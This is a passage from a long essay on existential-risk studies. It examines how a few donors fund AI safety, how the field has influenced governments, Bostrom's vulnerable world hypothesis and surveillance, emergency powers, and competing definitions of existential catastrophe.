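| Astralis Foundation | not listed | – | $100 million |
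| Five smaller funders | $7 million | 1% | $78 million |

These figures are rough, but no plausible correction would remove Coefficient's lead. Some money appears twice because one fund gives to another, and the list covers only grant-makers, so it leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety research. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, reported directing over $50 million in 2025, while Manifund quotes a later total of over $75 million.

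Coefficient Giving's share may fall in 2026, to 54% on the expected figures. Even that is probably too high, because its $1 billion is for catastrophic risks of every kind. In its March letter, Coefficient warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because it would rather build new organisations that can absorb more money later. It has since made some very large grants, including one of $160 million to a single organisation, announced in July. That is more than Coefficient spent on all technical AI safety research in 2025.

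The money comes from fewer people than the number of funding organisations suggests. Good Ventures supplied four-fifths of Coefficient's giving overall. If it supplied the same share of Coefficient's AI grants, Moskovitz and Tuna alone provided more than half of the 2025 total. Moskovitz has also joined Jaan Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and is covering $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) said that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been around for a long time, and that the public's growing interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from people new to the cause.

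The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it may profit from the technology whose dangers it pays people to study. By November it had not published a list of its AI grants. Other funders have tried to avoid such conflicts of interest. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient has begun investing in some AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient won't gain financially from the policies its grantees support.

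### What the donors want

The field's dependence on a few donors matters for representation only if the donors' values affect what they fund. Cremer and Kemp thought the techno-utopian vision appealed to key funders, and some current funding programs fit that vision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a 2026 round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", and Longview has a private fund concerned with digital minds.

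But these are small parts of the donors' budgets. The self-enhancement round was worth between $2 million and $4 million, the same as the fund's rounds for climate change and for animal welfare. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Someone devoted to reaching technological maturity could support these measures as temporary precautions, but the measures also address part of Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field recommends too little restraint.

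Coefficient Giving does not spend like a strong longtermist either. AI and other catastrophic risks received roughly two-fifths of its 2025 money in the two funds that Manifund counts. It also funds malaria prevention, better conditions for farm animals and campaigns for more housing. In its letter, it describes having to divide its budget between different "worldviews", which suggests that it hedges between moral outlooks.

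Cremer's account of reviewers who feared offending donors suggests that a few donors can still narrow a field without asking anyone to share their philosophy. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation after a researcher made public statements that the fund called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Other grantees now know that they can lose money over what they say in public, though this case isn't evidence that people lose grants for criticizing longtermism.

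The larger funds spread some of the judgement about grants across several people and organisations. Twelve part-time recommenders helped divide the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 money, and a new panel of outside organisations gives non-binding opinions on disputed grants. Cremer went much further, calling for the big funding bodies to be broken up.

### From access to influence

An adviser has influenced a political decision only if it would have been different without them. Neither access nor agreement is enough to show this, since an official may meet an adviser without being persuaded, or agree with an adviser without having learned anything from them. Most of the evidence is about access because access is easy to document.

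Cremer and Kemp's leading example is *Our Common Agenda* (2021), UN Secretary-General António Guterres's plans for the organisation. They credit scholars in the field with getting existential risks into the report. Guterres proposed regular reports on global risks, an envoy for future generations and a declaration on their behalf. In September 2024, governments adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as part of the Pact for the Future, which opens with a warning about catastrophic and existential risks.

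The field's scholars may well have influenced the wording of the UN declaration. They are much less likely to have brought future generations to the UN's attention, because UNESCO's member states adopted a declaration on that subject in 1997, five years before Bostrom defined existential risk. Neither declaration is binding.

Contact between the field and the UN has continued. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) thank a member of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction for help with their review. They also thank someone at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which receives money from Astralis. These acknowledgements show that researchers, UN staff and donor-funded advocates work together, but they don't show that anyone at the UN changed course as a result.

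Ord wrote *Future Proof* (2021) with two staff members of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that Cremer and Kemp describe as a channel for the field's advice to the government. The report called for Britain to have a chief risk officer. The government's Resilience Framework of December 2022 created a head of resilience, a similar but less independent role. But the COVID-19 pandemic had just given every government a reason to improve its planning, and a House of Lords committee had made its own recommendations on extreme risks a year earlier. At most, the think tank helped by having a proposal ready when ministers were looking for one.

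Ord also influenced a speech that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, gave to the UN General Assembly in September 2021. Johnson borrowed Ord's comparison of humanity to a reckless teenager to urge other countries to cut their emissions before the Glasgow climate conference. His focus on climate change did not reflect Ord's priorities, since Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at a hundredth of the risk from AI.

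Donors are linked more directly to the British government in AI research. The government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences. According to Manifund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. With many contributors and no published breakdown of their contributions, outsiders can't tell how much influence each one has.

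### Donor-funded staff in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to place AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that these fellows would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing and favour licensing rules that suited the leading AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellows were there to advance a donor's agenda.

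Even if that denial is true, the critics may have a point, because a funder need not instruct fellows if it supports a programme whose applicants already care about the same risks. However, congressional offices accept fellows from many sources and are free to ignore them, and a fellow who explains how AI works may help an office that wants quite different policies from the funder's.

Politico also reported, in December 2023, that staff at the think tank RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government about safety tests on their most powerful models. RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, confirmed their involvement. This is better evidence of causal influence, because helping to write an order is much closer to changing policy than working in a senator's office. Even so, the White House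 had asked for the order and could have found other drafters. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Donors have also paid to train many of the people whom governments and companies now hire. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and Coefficient Giving says the programme now takes around 100 at a time. It also quotes MATS's claim that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alumni make up a "meaningful portion" of the safety staff at some large companies and government institutes. This influence can outlast a president, because officials will still need experts and many of those available will have come through the same few programmes.

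The donor-backed lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong opposition from technology companies and investors. A year later, Newsom signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The first bill probably made the second one easier to pass, though Newsom had also asked a panel of academics for advice in between.

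### Money on the other side

The advocates now face opponents who are also well funded. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a network of political groups called Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI and opposes those who want stricter rules. In February 2026, Anthropic, an AI company that supports some regulation, responded by giving $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action.

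AI safety donors gave $566 million in 2025, several times Leading the Future's opening budget, but most of that money pays for research, training and salaries, and American charities may not support candidates for office. Spending on elections and lobbying is a fairer comparison, and the first known sums favour the industry by about five to one. Longview Philanthropy says it supported policy advocacy in the United States in 2025 but gives no figure.

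Companies can also outbid donors for staff. Some candidates Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. When a government looks for an expert, the best-informed people often work for the companies it wants to regulate.

The two sides overlap, so it is harder to say who speaks for whom. OpenAI's president pays for campaigns against strict regulation, while the OpenAI Foundation expects to become the second-largest funder of AI safety. The field's donors and the technology industry share wealth and geography, which gives critics of the field some reason to treat them as one elite, as they sometimes do. Members of this elite are nonetheless spending heavily to defeat one another on AI regulation.

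Politicians are also divided on AI safety. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will seek an agreement on human oversight and independent checks when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, so companies have no new duties yet.

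### Which ideas governments took up

Burnham's warning closely resembles what existential-risk researchers have said for twenty years, but by 2026 a prime minister could have heard it from many other people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of the AI experts it covers agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI, argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Existential-risk researchers helped develop the argument and donors helped spread it, but the later support of famous computer scientists probably did more to persuade governments.

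Cremer and Kemp's criticism began with Bostrom's definition of existential risk, so the contested values may show in official definitions too. The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This definition leaves out lost potential and technological maturity, so Congress adopted the field's term with the meaning that Cremer and Kemp would prefer. A RAND centre that works for the Department of Homeland Security produced the assessment that followed, which Jehn and colleagues list among the few broad surveys of the field.

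California's 2025 law is even further from Bostrom's view. It counts a risk as catastrophic if an AI model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Almost anyone would want to prevent such an incident. The UN's Declaration on Future Generations refers to people who do not yet exist and will inherit "this planet", which does not fit well with settling the galaxy. Burnham's demand that humans always keep control is hard to reconcile with a hope that digital minds will one day succeed us.

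People can support these texts without accepting total utilitarianism, transhumanism or strong longtermism. They need only think that mass death is bad, or that future people deserve some protection, as most survey respondents do. A few of the drafters may have had space settlement in mind, but supporting the texts doesn't require sharing that goal.

Values can also affect policy before anyone drafts a text, by determining which dangers have experts and advocates. In 2025, Longview helped to launch a $10 million consortium to revive private funding for work on nuclear weapons. Coefficient gave about 40 times as much to the funds that deal mainly with AI. A minister seeking advice on catastrophic risks will therefore find far more people ready to talk about AI than about nuclear war. Donors who doubted longtermism might have divided the money differently, or might have divided it the same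 way after seeing how fast AI improved.

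## Is it wrong or harmful if an unusual moral view is overrepresented?

Specialised fields tend to attract people with unusual priorities. Animal welfare charities employ many vegetarians, and hardly anyone thinks they should hire more meat-eaters to match the population. So the narrow membership of existential risk studies and the field's dependence on a few donors don't show that anything is wrong. Cremer and Kemp need a further argument that the prominence of one moral view harms other people or takes away a decision that was theirs to make.

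### The case for specialisation

When Cremer announced *Democratising Risk* online, one commenter replied that the field's unusual values might be good for everyone, because each moral community does best by its own standards when it has the most influence over what it cares about most. Total utilitarians care far more about existential risk than most people do, and have little influence over most other parts of public life. If they guide this small field while other people guide other fields, both groups may get more of what they want than if every field mirrored the population's values.

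Suppose there are two groups and two fields, extinction research and malaria control. Longtermists value full influence over extinction research at 9 points and over malaria control at 1. Humanitarians, who care mostly about people alive today, value the same influence at 2 and 8.

| Arrangement | Value to longtermists | Value to humanitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Each group has half the influence in both fields | 5 | 5 |
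| Each group runs the field it cares about most | 9 | 8 |
| The same, but longtermists secure a measure that costs humanitarians 4 points | 9 | 4 |

In the second row, both groups gain from specialising. The commenter claimed only that people who share a view should concentrate their influence to some extent, and didn't say how far. If so, a field's values don't have to match the population's.

The gain depends on the two groups wanting different things. Most survey respondents also want to prevent extinction, so they give up something when others run the field, though less than if it were their top priority. Many people, such as subsistence farmers in Malawi, also don't get to run some other area in exchange for leaving this one to philosophers in Oxford.

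The third row illustrates another commenter's reply that specialisation makes less sense the more a field's recommendations affect everyone else. If humanitarians lose more than 3 points from the measure, they would have been better off sharing both fields. The first commenter mostly agreed, but thought a small field could not dominate policy because modern democracies consult many groups before making a large change. Governor Newsom's veto of the 2024 California AI bill fits this view, but Biden's executive order on AI fits it less well because Congress never voted on it. Governments may skip much of the usual consultation in an emergency, when they are most likely to adopt extreme measures.

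### Surveillance against easily made weapons

Worldwide surveillance is a hard case for the specialisation argument, because people who reject surveillance would have to live under it too. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He says we were lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

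The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

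If anyone could make such a weapon from common materials, Bostrom thinks states would have to watch everybody closely enough to intercept the first attempt. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would flag suspicious behaviour, and a "freedom officer" would decide whether to send the police or a drone. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He writes that a country that refused to take part, even on the grounds that its constitution protected privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community".

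Cremer and Kemp call this Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his position. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says he hasn't settled whether more surveillance would be desirable overall. Besides the danger from despots, he warns that an intolerant majority could use surveillance to suppress unpopular ways of life. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

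But Bostrom's argument gives some reason to strengthen surveillance in advance even if the hypothesis is uncertain, so his defenders go too far if they say that it has no bearing on the present unless the hypothesis is true. He points out that a system for watching everyone would take many years to build, while the warning before an attack might be only hours or days. He makes the strength of this reason roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He accepts that a standby system, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", may make oppression more likely. But he adds that a well-intentioned project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a more dangerous one started in a crisis. He also discusses the dangers less than his defenders suggest, and announces that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because they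 are already well known.

Bostrom's wording gives some support to Cremer's reply that a paper's influence depends on how readers interpret it. The policy box says that a general defence against black balls of this kind would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a version for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe offer "no judgment" on the balance of arguments. But they end by telling readers who can influence policing or global governance that fundamental changes there "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". A hurried official could easily remember that sentence and forget the caveats.

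The Next Web (2019) called the paper's list of possible responses terrifying and summed up two of them as a surveillance state and a one-world government, but told readers that Bostrom wasn't endorsing the hypothesis as correct. In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a commenter corrected a misreading that seemed to be in good faith, and said that people often misread Bostrom on this subject. So the paper can be misunderstood, but Cremer worried about people with power, and neither she nor Kemp named a government that had expanded surveillance because of it. One reader who shared her worry suggested that such papers should either be labelled as philosophy or deal properly with the history of surveillance states.

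The case for surveillance depends less on techno-utopian values than this dispute suggests. Someone who cares only about people alive now still has strong reason to prevent the deaths of 15% of them. And *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* points out that longtermists don't have to support mass surveillance.

Values matter more when writers are ruling out options. Bostrom and van der Merwe dismiss a halt to all technological development as unrealistic, and so harmful that it would be "a catastrophe in its own right". *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay by a sceptic, questions whether we must assume that development will continue. Someone content with a stable Earth might think a lifetime of wearing a freedom tag much worse than a halt. If nearly everyone who studies the problem regards a halt as a catastrophe, governments may never hear a serious case for one.

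### How emergencies expand executive power

Cremer and Kemp also make a historical argument that doesn't depend on how anyone reads Bostrom. Emergency laws let governments set aside ordinary rules and oversight to act quickly and protect existing institutions. But the officials with these powers often have a large say in when the emergency ends, and frightened citizens are less likely to resist. Governments can justify more when people are more afraid, and few things are more frightening than extinction. Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments using emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide it from scrutiny.

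The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Cremer and Kemp argue that its provisions led to much of the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, and that routine use of emergency powers helped to destroy the Roman Republic and Weimar Germany.

Cremer and Kemp's closest parallel to existential risk is nuclear war. Because an attack could come so suddenly, the United States gave the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The same threat served to justify unprecedented secrecy, although Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

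Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. This doesn't prove that emergency powers cause deaths, since governments may use more of them where the rescue is already going badly. The historical cases have a similar weakness, because Cremer and Kemp chose emergencies that turned out badly. They note that governments used emergency powers more in 2020 than ever before, but most have since lifted their pandemic restrictions.

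An existential risk may be more dangerous in this respect because, unlike a flood, it has no obvious end. If anyone could make a black-ball weapon and no defence against it existed, the world would be permanently vulnerable on Bostrom's account, so the surveillance would have to be permanent too.

Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, warns that treating these threats as matters of national security could make them worse, and proposes a security policy that protects humankind instead of any one state. Hobson and Corry (2023), in a reply also titled *Existential security*, ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or extend power over it worldwide.

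Greater representation would not necessarily prevent abuses of emergency power. The US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Independent courts, constitutional rights and laws that expire unless legislators renew them may protect people better in an emergency, because they restrain majorities as well as experts.

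Because of response risk, it still matters whose values count. Suppose a surveillance system would lower the chance of devastation by two percentage points and raise the chance of a lasting tyranny by three. Someone who thinks the tyranny would be half as bad as the devastation should accept the system, because half of three is less than two. Someone who thinks the two would be equally bad should refuse it. Experts on weapons and policing can improve the two estimates, but they have no special authority to decide how bad tyranny is. If one moral community sets that value for everyone, other people have to bear a risk they would have refused.

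### Being right and having the right to decide

A defender of the techno-utopian approach could answer that it might be correct. One of Cremer and Kemp's critics pointed out that a few centuries ago most people held views about women, animals and other races that we now find abhorrent. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, campaigned against slavery in the 1730s, when many Quakers still owned slaves, and his community disowned him. If a moral view were acceptable only once most people shared it, Lay would have had to keep quiet.

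Cremer and Kemp don't say that popularity determines which moral views are right, so this objection doesn't address their main claim. It also relies on favourable cases, because we remember the lone moralists whose views later prevailed and forget the much larger number whose views were foolish or cruel. Another commenter suggested that a small group that disagrees with most of humanity should study how similar groups went wrong in the past. That seems more useful than feeling embarrassed or proud about being in a minority.

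The more important reply is that being right about a question doesn't give anyone the authority to decide it, just as a surgeon who knows best still needs the patient's consent. Lay wrote, preached and staged protests against slavery, and in 1758, a year before his death, the Quakers of Philadelphia agreed to act against members who bought or sold slaves. He needed freedom to speak but no power over the people who disagreed with him. On this account, techno-utopian writers may argue for their view as hard as they like, but other people keep the right to reject it.

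The history of abolition also complicates this reply. Persuasion wasn't enough in the American South, where slavery ended through war, and few people today think that slaveholders had a right to be consulted first. Some moral truths seem to limit what even a legitimate majority may do. A longtermist could say that no generation has the right to gamble away the future of all the others.

Whether that comparison holds depends partly on how confident we can be. Enslaved people could testify to what was being done to them, and emancipation ended one group's coercion of another. No one can give comparable testimony that a life that never begins is as great a loss as a death, and many philosophers who have studied that claim closely reject it. Someone who is 80% sure of it has good reason to spend their own money on that basis. But being 80% sure is a much weaker reason to put cameras round other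 people's necks, because those people would be harmed if the claim were wrong.

People on every side are also often confident. A steward of the Earth may feel just as certain that settling space would be a crime, and could claim the same permission to prevent it by force. A rule that let people impose whatever they were sure of would favour the most powerful confident group, and there is no reason to expect that group to be right. People who disagree about ethics therefore need a way to decide that doesn't assume one side's answer from the start.

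### Does ignoring future people make a decision undemocratic?

The commenter who defended specialisation also argued that the charge of being undemocratic applies to Cremer and Kemp themselves. If humanity has a long future, the people alive now are a small and privileged minority, and most moral views let them decide in their own favour, while future generations have no vote. The commenter compared longtermists' large role in the field to Reconstruction after the American Civil War, when the Union placed the defeated Southern states under military government to protect the rights of African Americans. Military rule was undemocratic in one sense, but the alternative would have been undemocratic too.

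The comparison leaves out the fact that the freed people of the South could say what they wanted. Black men voted in large numbers under Reconstruction, and about 2,000 of them held public office, so they could support or oppose what others did in their name. The people of the year 3000 can't be asked whether they want a galactic civilisation, and they never chose longtermists to speak for them. They may care more about wilderness, religion or remaining biologically human.

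Counting future people as voters would also give whoever voted on their behalf enough power to win every vote. The 10¹⁴ future lives in the bednet calculation would outnumber the eight billion people alive today by 12,500 to one.

A further problem is that if humanity goes extinct, the future people in that calculation never exist, so nobody has taken a vote away from them. The democratic argument therefore works best for harms to people who will exist, such as pollution, debt or an inherited dictatorship. It gives much less support to the total utilitarian concern that happy lives might never begin.

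The same commenter suggested that total utilitarianism is in one way more democratic than its rivals, because it counts everyone equally. But counting everyone's welfare equally doesn't give everyone a say. A kind dictator, for example, could weigh every subject's happiness equally without holding elections.

Part of the argument holds despite these objections. Voters and politicians have an interest in passing burdens on to people who can't yet complain, and a perfectly representative field might share that bias. A field that overrepresents people who worry about the future could help correct it. This is a reason to want strong advocates for future people, provided others can overrule those advocates, and they don't have to be total utilitarians.

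### Private money and public power

Donors can have a lot of power without forcing anyone to do anything. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny. Voters can't remove the head of a foundation, and a foundation has no customers who can take their business elsewhere. Other taxpayers also often help pay for a purpose they didn't choose. If a donor deducts a $1,000 gift from income taxed at 35%, the treasury loses $350.

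Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a gift can do good and still be objectionable. It may make people dependent on a donor's goodwill, or override their judgement about matters they should decide for themselves. Abolishing the tax deduction would not remove this problem. Existential-risk donors face an unusual version of it, because they hope to benefit everyone on Earth, and most of those people don't know about the gift and couldn't decline it.

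Reich also offers one of the best defences of foundations. Politicians have to think about the next election and companies about their profits, while a foundation can pay for slow, risky experiments. If an experiment works, the public can decide whether to adopt it. This argument applies well to research on rare disasters, since politicians get little credit for preventing them.

The contraceptive pill illustrates both sides. The heiress Katharine McCormick paid for most of its development in the 1950s, when the US government would not fund such research and some states still banned contraceptives. Though her views were unpopular, her funding gave many millions of women a choice they wanted. But the researchers also ran large trials in Puerto Rico, where many of the women did not know they were in an experiment. McCormick did not need anyone's permission to fund laboratory work, but the women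 in the trials had a right to know about the risks and refuse them.

Cremer's proposal to break up the big funding bodies would spread influence more widely. The commenter objected that only the donors could carry it out, and that they would have to hand most of their money to people who don't share their values. Giving the money to a government would let its citizens decide how to spend it, but people in other countries, who could die in the same pandemic, would still have no say. Neither change would give everyone affected by the spending a say in it. Donors could do more for outsiders by funding critics and rival approaches, and by publishing the reasons for their grants.

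Reich's defence also covers some kinds of spending better than others. It assumes that the public can examine the results of an experiment and reject them. The public can do this with a study of how to feed people after a volcanic winter. It is less able to do so when donors pay for the staff who advise on a law, or for nearly all the experts a government could consult, because the donors then influence the people who are supposed to check them.

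### When overrepresentation does harm

An unusual moral view can dominate a field harmlessly if outsiders are free to ignore its conclusions and have the means to do rival work. Under these conditions, even a badly mistaken view does limited damage. For example, total utilitarians who study emergency food at their own expense take nothing from people who reject total utilitarianism, and the research may one day save those people's lives.

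Overrepresentation does harm when a group's values expose other people to burdens or dangers those people would have good reason to refuse, or when they keep decision-makers from hearing about a reasonable option. The harm is worst when nobody can opt out and the decision is hard to reverse, as with permanent surveillance. A group can also wrong people without harming them. If a few experts secretly imposed a surveillance system and it prevented a massacre, the people under it would be better off, but they could still complain that nobody had asked them.

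Blocking every measure that lacks wide support would not solve the problem, because inaction also imposes risks. If the majority refuses stricter control of laboratories, people who would gladly accept it still have to live with the danger. Supporters and opponents of a measure can each complain that the other side is risking their lives, whichever side is larger.

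## Which existential risks matter on most moral views?

People who disagree about ethics can avoid some of these disputes by starting with dangers that nearly all of them want to reduce. An asteroid that would kill everyone is an obvious candidate, but permanent technological stagnation, which Bostrom also classes as an existential catastrophe, is a much weaker one. The field's main definitions differ on such cases, and all of them depend on a judgement about value.

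### Three definitions and a world without new technology

In a 2020 interview, Ord said Earth should stay habitable for complex life for another 500 million to a billion years, until the brightening sun makes it too hot. If technology stopped advancing for good at about today's level, while people remained free and reasonably well off, their society could therefore last at least 2,500 times as long as our species has existed.

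The value judgement in Bostrom's 2013 account is visible in his list of catastrophes, which includes both a permanent plateau before technological maturity and a collapse with no recovery. Cremer and Kemp count this visibility as an advantage, since readers who don't share Bostrom's values know what to reject.

Ord refers instead to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In the interview, he explained that potential means the value of the best worlds we could realistically reach, so how much is lost depends on what we judge to be best. Stagnation destroys nearly all our potential if a galaxy full of happy minds would be far better than a happy Earth, but very little if a fair and beautiful Earth is about as good as things can get.

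Cremer and Kemp object that leaving "potential" undefined hides the value judgement without removing it. They also find Ord's plan circular. He wants humanity to reduce existential risks first and decide what its potential is afterwards, in the Long Reflection, but nobody can tell which risks threaten that potential without some idea of what it is. They grant that he has a partial answer, since almost nobody wants to live in a nuclear winter and an asteroid strike would rule out many plausibly good futures at once.

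The third definition, from Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large share of the future's expected value, whether or not the loss turns out to be permanent. This avoids a problem with definitions that require permanence. If a totalitarian regime took over the world and there was only a slight chance of ever escaping, a later escape would mean that the takeover had never been an existential catastrophe. In the third definition, value means whatever we care about, so which events count depends on who "we" are.

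A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction and will otherwise settle space. A permanent ban on new technology would remove the risk but produce the stagnant world. Two people accept these facts. Both value extinction at 0 and the space-faring future at 100, but they disagree about the value of the stagnant world.

| | Value of the stagnant world | Expected value without the ban | Expected value with the ban | Change |
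|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone content with a good life on Earth | 90 | 83 | 90 | 8% gain |
| Someone who wants a vast future | 1 | 83 | 1 | 99% loss |

The first person considers the ban a modest improvement, while the second considers it an existential catastrophe. If the risk of extinction were below 10%, the first person would consider the ban a loss, but not a large one, however low the risk was.

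Stagnation through slow drift would be a harder case. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom compares us with the most optimistic future we could reach, so missing a great opportunity counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to speak of events, and they call an event that greatly raises expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. On their view, a world that slowly stopped inventing things might have missed a eucatastrophe without suffering a catastrophe. They also advise using "extinction risk" whenever that simpler term will do.

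### Greaves on what counts as a catastrophe

Even extinction is hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) first considers defining it as the end of the human species, but identifies two problems. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern must be premature extinction. Second, Greaves thinks that it need not be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if our descendants evolved into another species or if other intelligent and sentient beings replaced us. The amended definition is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

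If AI killed every human being and conscious machines then flourished for a million years, most people would call that human extinction, but it wouldn't count as extinction under the amended definition. Greaves classes definitions of this type as purely descriptive, and an observer could check whether intelligent, sentient life existed without making a moral judgement. But Greaves chose intelligence and sentience as the test because, on this account, they make humans morally special. Someone who values humanity for its own sake would choose a different test.

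Greaves also argues that Ord's "potential", once made precise, amounts to expected value. If potential meant the best future that remains possible, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would hardly reduce it. To explain why such a dictatorship is a disaster, a definition of potential has to include how unlikely good futures have become.

The resulting definition uses extinction as a yardstick. An event is an existential catastrophe if

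expected value before − expected value after the event > α × (expected value before − expected value after immediate, painless extinction)

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. The value "after the event" covers what the event would cause and leaves out what it would merely reveal. If a dictatorship is secretly impossible to overthrow and its subjects find this out years later, the catastrophe was the takeover, though their hopes collapse only on the day of the discovery.

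This yardstick works only if extinction would be very bad. For someone who thinks humanity does barely more good than harm, the right-hand side is close to zero, and even a small setback would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that such a person needs a different benchmark and lists reasons people doubt that extinction would be so bad. Some think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, some care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, and some think other animals would be better off without us.

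But Greaves expects that even these people would regard some other disasters, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, as existential catastrophes. People who disagree about extinction may therefore agree about a few dystopias. Cremer and Kemp suggest that it would be easier to identify dystopias most moral theories reject than to agree on what humanity's potential is.

### Can the science of risk do without ethics?

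Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of risks from ethics, which would divide the field into four areas. Extinction ethics is the study of how good or bad the end of humanity would be, and existential ethics is the study of how good or bad different kinds of society are, including present ones. The other two areas are more scientific and cover the possible causes of global catastrophes and of human extinction.

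This division makes sense for much of the field's work. A virologist can estimate how far an engineered virus would spread without deciding whether our descendants should live in computers. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that risk analysis will always depend partly on values, and that people need some existential ethics to judge whether a measure against a risk is proportionate.

The division is harder to maintain when someone has to set priorities. Ord's estimates make engineered pandemics about thirty times as great an existential risk as nuclear war. But Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also quote his estimate of about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years, whether or not humanity recovers. The comparable figure for pandemics would be his 3% plus the chance of a pandemic that kills billions without ending civilisation.

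Scientists can estimate these probabilities without making ethical judgments, but a funder with one grant to make has to decide which risk to reduce. If the aim is to prevent existential catastrophe, pandemics are a much higher priority than nuclear war. The two are much closer in priority if the aim is to prevent billions of deaths, and nuclear war might rank first. Shulman and Thornley expect that a government guided by strong longtermism would move money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics for this reason.

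Values can also influence which estimates researchers make. Cremer and Kemp criticise researchers for taking one hazard at a time and asking whether it could kill everyone. This approach gives more weight to AI, where people can imagine many ways to die, than to climate change, where much better data limit speculation. Cremer and Kemp would instead ask how much each process adds to the overall chance of extinction, including by making other disasters more likely or harder to survive. That is a better scientific question, but someone still has to choose extinction as the outcome to study, and a researcher more worried about permanent tyranny would collect different data.

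Separation therefore seems more practical as a rule for reporting results than as a way to divide the work. A single figure for "existential risk" already reflects some judgement about how much each outcome matters. Researchers could instead give separate estimates for extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity and a lasting dictatorship, and let readers weigh them by their own values.

### Reasons that don't depend on counting future lives

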